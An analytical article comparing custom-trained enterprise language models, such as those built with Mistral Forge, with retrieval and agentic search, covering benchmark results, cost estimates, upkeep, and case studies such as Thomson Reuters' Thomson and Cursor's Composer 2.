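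Questions about a whole collection are harder still. If someone asks why the Lyon branch rejected 400 applications last year, eight retrieved passages cover at most 2% of the files. Training on all 400 could teach the model the common reasons, but it wouldn't give a reliable count of them, which should come from a database.

Tang and colleagues show that training can help with questions that combine several documents. On a test built from 609 articles, rewriting the articles and training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.9% to 86.6%, though the model couldn't consult the articles when answering. They mainly compared their method with other training methods, so the results don't show whether retrieval would have done as well.

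Agentic search lets the model search repeatedly, open documents and decide what to look for next. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a model using it answered 92% of FinanceBench questions correctly, within two points of its score when given the right documents. On BRIGHT, a test of difficult searches, it put the right document first 5.9 times as often as a single search and used 2.6 times as many tokens.

The 92% is far above the 60% that Han's team got by combining training and retrieval, but it came from a strong reasoning model, while Han's team used an 8-billion-parameter one. The gap is therefore little evidence about the value of training. It does suggest that a bank should try agentic search with a good general model before paying for training.

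Agentic search doesn't always outperform simpler retrieval by much. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports 82.2% for Gemini 3 Pro as an agent with a keyword search tool, and 78.6% with Google's ready-made retrieval service. An agent with fewer limits, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read over 270 million tokens during the test, cost $850 and was less accurate than the same model with keyword search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that agents cost up to 3.6 times as much as a well-designed retrieval system, which could match or beat them.

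Long prompts avoid the search but cost more. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), retrieval used about 8,500 tokens and cost 0.45 cents per question. The long prompts averaged 248,000 tokens and cost 11.8 cents, 26 times as much.

### The cost of adding ten million tokens of policy

Suppose the bank wants a model to answer questions about 14,000 pages of policy, or ten million tokens. The following prices and quantities are assumptions, apart from the token prices, which are Mistral's launch prices for Small 4:

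- $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens
- $0.10 per million tokens to index documents
- $3 per processor-hour, at 400 trillion useful operations per second
- $10 for each question and answer that an expert writes
- 3,000 input tokens per question with retrieval, 100 without it, and 300 output tokens either way

| Method | Set-up | Cost of a million questions |
|---|---|---|
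| Long prompts of 250,000 tokens | Almost nothing | $37,700 |
| Retrieval | $1 | $630 |
| Agentic search | $1 | Up to $2,270 |
| SFT on 5,000 expert examples | $50,000 | $195 |
| Continued pretraining on the original text | $1.50 | $195 |
| Continued pretraining on rewritten text | $2,150 | $195 |
| Rewritten text and retrieval | $2,151 | $630 |

The experiments suggest that the $1.50 run would achieve little or even do harm. The estimate for training on rewritten text is based on a result from Han and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter model needed 142 synthetic tokens per original token to match retrieval. At that ratio, the rewritten text would total 1.42 billion tokens. If each rewrite uses 5,000 input tokens and produces 1,000 output tokens, generating all the text costs $1,900. Training Small 4 on this text twice, with 10% replay data, takes another 78 processor-hours, or about $230.

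Long prompts also need a retrieval step, because Small 4 accepts at most 256,000 tokens and only 2.5% of the policies can be included.

The table leaves out most of the staff costs, such as $67,000 for two months' work by an engineer paid $400,000 a year. It also uses the shared price for the bank's custom model, although a supplier can't normally serve other customers with the bank's private weights. Renting four H100 processors all year to run Small 4 would cost $105,000. Shared retrieval, at $630 per million questions, would cost more than that only above 167 million questions a year. If the bank has to run its own server anyway for confidentiality, this cost applies to every method.

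Now the bank lowers its upper limit for exceptions from 45% to 43%. With retrieval, updating the index costs a fraction of a cent.

The model was trained on thousands of rewritten texts that state the old limit, so adding one correction may not be enough. It is safer to correct the documents, rewrite the affected ones again and retrain from the original checkpoint. If 200 pages mention the limit, rewriting them costs about $27, and retraining costs another $230. The delay is a bigger problem, because the old version may stay in use until the bank has tested the new one.

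Using both methods doesn't fully solve this, because the retrieved page lists 43% while training has made the model more likely to answer 45%. The main experiments with synthetic text used documents that never changed, so they don't show which number a model would give. The bank should test this directly or keep frequently changing figures out of the training text.

### Large archives and reinforcement learning

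These experiments used far less text than many Forge customers would have. The company filings in Han's test come to about 22 million tokens, while the bank's full archive of ten million pages has seven billion. At 142 synthetic tokens for each original one, the bank would need about a trillion synthetic tokens. Under the assumptions above, generating them would cost $1.3 million and training on them $164,000. The bank might need far fewer, since a loan archive already contains thousands of different cases where the same rules apply.

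Models might also find it harder to recall facts from larger collections. Lin and colleagues saw recall drop substantially when they added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set. The model's answers were still sensible but often wrong. For example, it would name someone who had won an award in a different year. They restored its accuracy by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general text. In their largest run, only 2.5% of the training steps used the documents they were testing.

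The same team then rewrote all six million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens. Training on this text raised an 8-billion-parameter model's SimpleQA score from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is a large gain for a small model, but the new score is far below the 66% it reached on a subset of these questions after studying only the relevant articles. A Forge customer might do better with a larger model, which can store more. But larger models are also better at using retrieved documents, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

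Most of the tests use short questions whose answers appear in a document. Using an unfamiliar programming language, or judging whether a credit committee would accept a file, requires more than looking up facts. Retrieval alone did badly on C3 AI's internal coding test, so results from one kind of work may not apply to another.

The biggest gap concerns reinforcement learning on a company's own tasks, which Mistral used for its hedge fund customer. *KARL* (2026) comes closest to filling it. It trains agents to search business documents, including tasks that require combining facts from internal notes. With enough computation per question, the trained agent beat the strongest closed models in its comparison. This kind of training teaches a model to search well and leaves the facts in an index, where a company can still update them.

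A direct test of Mistral's claim would compare a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on the company's tasks, running each with and without agentic search. All four configurations would need the same documents and a fresh set of tasks, including some that depend on a rule that changed after training.

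## Do enterprises need their own models?

In the controlled experiments, training worked about as well as retrieval on small collections of documents, and the two together worked best. A company could therefore gain something from a custom model, but the case for paying for one rests on four premises:

1. The company's valuable knowledge is private, so general models haven't learned it.
2. Prompting and retrieval can't supply that knowledge well enough.
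3. The custom model's advantage lasts beyond the next general model.
4. The company can bear the cost of building the model and keeping it up to date.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. If a company gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. But some organisations have other reasons to train a model. HTX and DSO wanted their staff to learn how to train one, and the staff can learn this even if retrieval would have given better answers.

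### Is the valuable knowledge private?

Salamanca defends this premise by arguing that competitors can buy the same general models, so an advantage has to come from information they don't have. Lorica extends this argument to language, workflows and judgement that public data covers poorly. His examples include Cisco, which further trained a small Llama model on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and ByteDance, which wanted a model that understands online shopping.

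The argument is most convincing for judgement that nobody has written down. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Lawyers negotiate indemnities hard in most commercial contracts, but an indemnity is almost never the main issue in a confidentiality agreement. A model that has learned only legal doctrine would flag it in both and waste the lawyer's time.

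But a model can't be trained on judgement like this until someone records it. At Thomson Reuters, senior lawyers worked full-time for months to list what a good answer to each hard question must contain. Experts also disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten, and their marks deviated by nearly two points on average. A model trained on such marks may learn a blend of standards that none of the experts would accept.

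Many companies already have trouble managing their documents. Patience (2026), in *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG*, cites a survey by his firm, Futurum, in which 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data. The survey doesn't show how many companies have data good enough for training. Untidy documents harm retrieval too, but engineers can trace a bad search result to a file and fix it, which is much harder with a mistake in a model's weights.

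Some knowledge is also less private than its owner thinks. Nvidia's general model scored within two points of Phoenix on the Home Team's own terminology and operations. A company can check for this cheaply before training a model by asking a general model a few hundred of its own questions.

### Can prompting and retrieval supply it?

Salamanca told VentureBeat that some customers' problems are "things that no MCP server would ever solve". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

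Crashtral, Mistral's car-crash model, is a good example of what she means. Retrieval can't show how a new car design will crumple, because no document contains that information. An agent could run a conventional simulation instead, but Mistral says that takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, while Crashtral makes a prediction in seconds.

Mistral's own *Introducing Agentic Search*, published in August 2026, provides some of the best evidence that enterprises don't need custom models to answer questions about documents. It compares agentic search with ordinary retrieval, which searches once. With agentic search, the share of correct answers rose from 26.7% to 86% on FinanceBench, and from 6.3% to 51.9% on OfficeQA Pro, which has questions about tables spread over several documents.

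One question was about total US defence spending in calendar year 1953. The first search found figures only for January to June, and the ordinary system had to stop there. The agentic system searched again, found a February 1954 bulletin with all twelve months, and added up the figures in its table. Mistral writes that these tools need no fine-tuning.

Much of the frustration with RAG therefore seems to come from searching only once, which a company can fix without training a model. But the agentic system got nearly half of the OfficeQA Pro questions wrong, so training could still help.

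In March, Patience asked whether Mistral would publish accuracy comparisons between Forge-trained models and retrieval-based alternatives from OpenAI and Google within two quarters. Mistral doesn't appear to have published any by early December. The August tests compare two kinds of retrieval, and the Apollo tests cover gaps in Greek texts rather than questions about a company's documents.

The closest available evidence comes from Thomson Reuters. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a test of 53 legal research questions in which the company's model, Thomson, searched its legal databases while two leading general models searched the open web. Thomson supported 83% of its claims with the sources it cited, compared with 65% and 68% for the general models. Kardos-Nyheim presents this as proof of the model's reliability, but Thomson had better sources to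 search, which may explain the gap.

Thomson Reuters also tested all three models with the same sources, LawNext reports. Thomson did not lead when the models had only the web. When they also had the company's own content, it beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only narrowly, according to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the original gap therefore came from access to the databases, and Thomson Reuters could have closed most of it by connecting a rented model to them.

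### Does the advantage outlast the next general model?

General models improve within months, and a newer one can provide most of the gain from custom training. Chen and colleagues report that training raised Thomson's average score on legal tests to 78.4%, from 73.3% for its base model, Qwen3.5. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, two months before Thomson's launch, scored 78.1% without that training. Switching from Qwen3.5 to GLM-5.2 would therefore have gained 4.8 of the 5.1 points. GLM-5.2 also scored 56% on coding, compared with Thomson's 40%.

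Chen and colleagues estimate that their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading AI companies. That is impressive for a final run costing $450,000, but it is a short lead for a project that took two years.

Forge customers may also find that a newer general model outperforms their custom one. Seven months after it launched Forge, Mistral AI described Large 4 as the best open model for finance and law. A bank that trained Small 4 on its loan files in the spring would have to check whether Large 4 with retrieval, but no training on those files, now does better.

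One answer is to **repeat the training** on a newer base model. Thomson Reuters has changed its base model nearly half a dozen times, and Kardos-Nyheim calls progress in open models "a tide that Thomson moves with". Each new version costs much less than the first, but the gain may shrink because a stronger base model has less to learn from the same documents. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told LawNext that Thomson only needs to lead in law and can fall behind elsewhere.

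A company can also train a **small model** to be good at the topics it needs. This helps because small models "cannot be as good on every topic as their larger counterparts", as Lacroix told the trade site Techstrong. Mistral has long favoured small models. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches Mistral 3, a family of open models* describes the release of ten models, for platforms ranging from smartphones to company clouds, as a bet against ever-larger proprietary systems.

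The smaller version of Thomson supports Lacroix's view. It has 35 billion parameters and scored 75.2% on the legal tests, ahead of Qwen3.5 without legal training, which is 11 times its size. The comparison is rough because the two models may have run with different reasoning settings. The small model was built on the newer Qwen3.6, which had already scored 72.7%, so most of the catching up came from Alibaba's progress and only 2.5 points from legal training. Still, a company that runs millions of similar tasks could save a lot of money with such a model.

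The third reply is **stability**. Salamanca warned that an update to a closed model can break a customer's product. In July, Mensch added that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with those customers (Stan, 2026, *Mistral CEO*). Thomson Reuters has some experience of this competition, since Anthropic supplies it with models and also sells a legal tool. But an open-weight model without custom training is just as stable as one with it, so stability is a reason to train only if the company would otherwise have to fine-tune a closed model.

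### Does the model matter if agents can call any of them?

Patience also asks whether the underlying model matters less once companies use agents. An agent can call any supplier's model, so a company could spend its money on the agent's tools and instructions and switch models whenever a better one appears.

CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, partly supports his view. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel Legal with Anthropic's software for making agents, so that it can plan a task and delegate parts of it. Thomson, the company's own model, is mainly used for high-volume document review. Even a company with a strong model of its own evidently finds it worthwhile to rent another for some of the planning.

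Salamanca replied to this objection at launch, arguing that agents need customisation too, because reinforcement learning can teach a model the reasoning patterns and document types that a company's work involves. *Own Your Intelligence*, a newsletter article about Forge, adds that an agent may look up a policy at every step, and one wrong document can spoil everything that follows. A 12-step job succeeds 54% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 89% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time.

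The arithmetic is right, but the article gives no evidence that recalling a policy from the weights is more reliable than looking it up. The bank's trained model might apply last year's lending limit at all 12 steps. Agents can also check their work, so a mistake at one step doesn't have to ruin the job.

Cursor provides better evidence for Salamanca's view. Composer 2 was trained in close copies of Cursor's product and scored 25 points higher than its base model on Cursor's own test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the success to large-scale training on tasks that closely match the real work. Thomson also improved on general agent tests, from 85.5% to 89.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

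Both companies sell many customers a product with a fairly stable set of tools, but a bank that often replaces its software would have to keep rebuilding the practice environment. The bank could also use both approaches, with an agent that sends loan exceptions to a custom model and everything else to whichever general model is best at the time.

### Can the company bear the cost and upkeep?

Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warned two days after the launch that customers would have extra work managing models and governing their use, and would need more skilled staff. Mistral says that Forge includes the tools for this work and that its scientists can help. The tools can detect that a model has got worse at French, but someone still has to find the cause and decide whether to release the model.

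Kardos-Nyheim argues that the scarce resources are a large private archive and "the people who know what correct looks like", more than computing. Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 attorney-editors, so it can make this argument more easily than most companies.

A simple calculation shows how much use a large programme needs if it is to pay for itself through lower running costs. Suppose the programme costs $40 million, as Thomson did, and the custom model saves $4 per million tokens compared with a rented one:

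$40,000,000 ÷ $4 per million tokens = 10 trillion tokens

With retrieval, each question to the bank's model uses 3,300 tokens, so 10 trillion tokens would cover about 3 billion questions. If 10,000 employees each asked 20 questions a day, 250 days a year, they would take about 60 years to ask that many.

Even a company with enough traffic can't count on the saving staying at $4 per million tokens. Suppose a custom model costs $1 per million tokens to run and a rented one costs $5. At those prices, a company that uses 3.33 trillion tokens a year would recover the $40 million in three years. But if the rented model's price halves each year, the saving falls to $1.50 in the second year and $0.25 in the third.

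| Year | Rented price per million tokens | Saving per million tokens | Saving for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $13.3 million |
| 2 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $5.0 million |
| 3 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.8 million |

The company would save $19 million over three years, less than half of what it spent. Its own running costs might fall too, but it would also have to pay for upkeep. If each new version of Thomson cost $7 million, as estimated earlier, one update a year would use up the savings on 1.75 trillion tokens, even at the full $4 per million tokens.

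Small projects look much better. If the bank spends $5,000 on computing, $100,000 on a scientist for three months and $50,000 on expert examples, it breaks even after 39 billion tokens, or about 12 million questions. Its 10,000 employees would ask that many in under three months. This assumes that the $4 saving already accounts for server costs. But the bank would save about as much by switching to an untrained Small 4, so the saving is due to training only if the untrained model isn't good enough for the job.

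A company that sells its model's output can also earn more if the answers improve. Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel has more than a million customers, so $40 million comes to less than $40 per customer. If the company persuades enough of them to stay or pay more, lower running costs hardly matter. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* argues that this probably won't be easy, because performance improves relatively little.

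### The cases compared

The costs in the table cover different things. Thomson's includes two years of salaries, while Apollo's covers only the final training run.

| Model | Starting weights | Data | Cost | Measured gain | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix (HTX) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.3 trillion tokens, mostly general | $0.8–3.3 million in computing (estimate) | 25 points on Singapore law | Qwen 3.5 without retrieval |
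| DSO's MoE model | Probably random | Includes Southeast Asian languages | Not public | "Leading performance in its class" | Unnamed models |
| BloombergGPT | Random | 709 billion tokens, half financial | $2.7 million for the final run (estimate) | 8 points on financial tests | BLOOM, an open model of the time |
| Apollo | Mistral Small | 600 million words of Greek, plus papyri and inscriptions | $200 for the final run (estimate) | 26 points on gaps of unknown length | Claude Opus 4.8 |
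| Ericsson's code translator | Codestral | Internal code | Not public | None published | – |
| Hedge fund's model | A Mistral model | The fund's own benchmarks | Not public | None published | – |
| Narwhal (C3 AI) | Various open models | Private code and documents | Not public | No pass rate given | Retrieval passed 11%, agents about 60% |
| Thomson | Qwen3.5 | 200 billion tokens, then legal research tasks | $40 million in all | 5.5 points overall | Its base model |
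| Composer 2 (Cursor) | Kimi K2.5 | Mostly code, then practice tasks | Not public | 25 points on Cursor's test | Its base model |
| Reddit's moderation model | Amazon Nova | Reddit's own moderation data, mixed with Amazon's training data | $100,000 a year at list price, plus computing | 25% fewer missed threats | No starting value given |

Most of these projects started from weights that another company had trained. BloombergGPT is the only one that certainly started from random weights, and general models soon overtook it. The projects with measured gains also had tests that resembled the work and people who could judge the answers. Often the company that trained the model also wrote the test, so outsiders can't easily confirm the result.

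Thomson is the only model in the table with a published comparison in which the base model could use the same search tools. On legal research, its reports were somewhat more complete than Qwen3.5's but slightly less well supported by their sources. Training helped here, but much less than a buyer might expect from the bigger numbers in the table.

The largest gains came from training a model on an unusual task in the form it would take in use. Apollo trained by filling in thousands of artificial gaps, and Composer trained in copies of Cursor. Knowledge that other developers could find in public text gave a weaker advantage, as in Bloomberg's case.

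The organisations also need different things from their models. Thomson Reuters and Cursor can spread the cost over many customers but have to keep up with rivals. DSO wants to be able to operate without foreign suppliers. Ericsson may need its model only until it has translated the old code, so it wouldn't matter much if a better general model came out a year later.

### How large is the market?

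Patience concludes that Forge serves "a real but narrow segment" that includes drug research, chip design, specialised legal analysis and defence work with classified data. Customer service was the most popular use of generative AI in another Futurum survey, and he thinks a general model with good prompts or light fine-tuning can handle it. He also points out that early partners like ASML and Ericsson have structured data and technical staff that most companies lack.

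The analysts CIO quoted at launch disagreed about how much demand there would be. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, the most positive, argued that fully customised models can be more accurate than RAG and give companies in finance, law and healthcare more control over their AI, though he offered no measurements. Tulika Sheel expected most companies to stay with fine-tuning and RAG, but thought custom models could suit heavily regulated or multilingual work.

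Faisal Kawoosa of the research firm Techarc expected companies to experiment with Forge but not to deploy it seriously for at least two years. That already looks too pessimistic for well-funded government agencies, since Home Team officers were using Phoenix within three months of Forge's launch. But HTX and Mistral had started work a year before the launch, so Kawoosa may still be right about ordinary companies that started in March.

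Mistral hasn't published how many customers Forge has or how many Forge models are in daily use. The closest figure is in the Crashtral announcement, where Mistral reports that ten leading companies in cars, aerospace, semiconductors and manufacturing chose it in 2026 as their partner for "Sovereign AI in engineering". They include five of Europe's top ten industrial companies. Mistral doesn't say how many of its ten partners are training a model, and some may only be running standard ones.

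Mistral's target customers are fairly close to the narrow market Patience describes. Its *Forge* page lists four uses: modernising old code, learning an engineering firm's documents and vocabulary, detecting cyberattacks from a company's records, and doing research for quantitative trading. Marjorie Janiewicz, the chief revenue officer, named governments, financial institutions and manufacturers as the main targets, according to *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*.

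Even in finance, Mistral sells an alternative to training a custom model. Its Studio platform lets a company build agents that combine a general model, such as Large 4, with the company's own documents and systems. Mistral says two banks, ABANCA and BNP Paribas, already use Studio to automate tasks.
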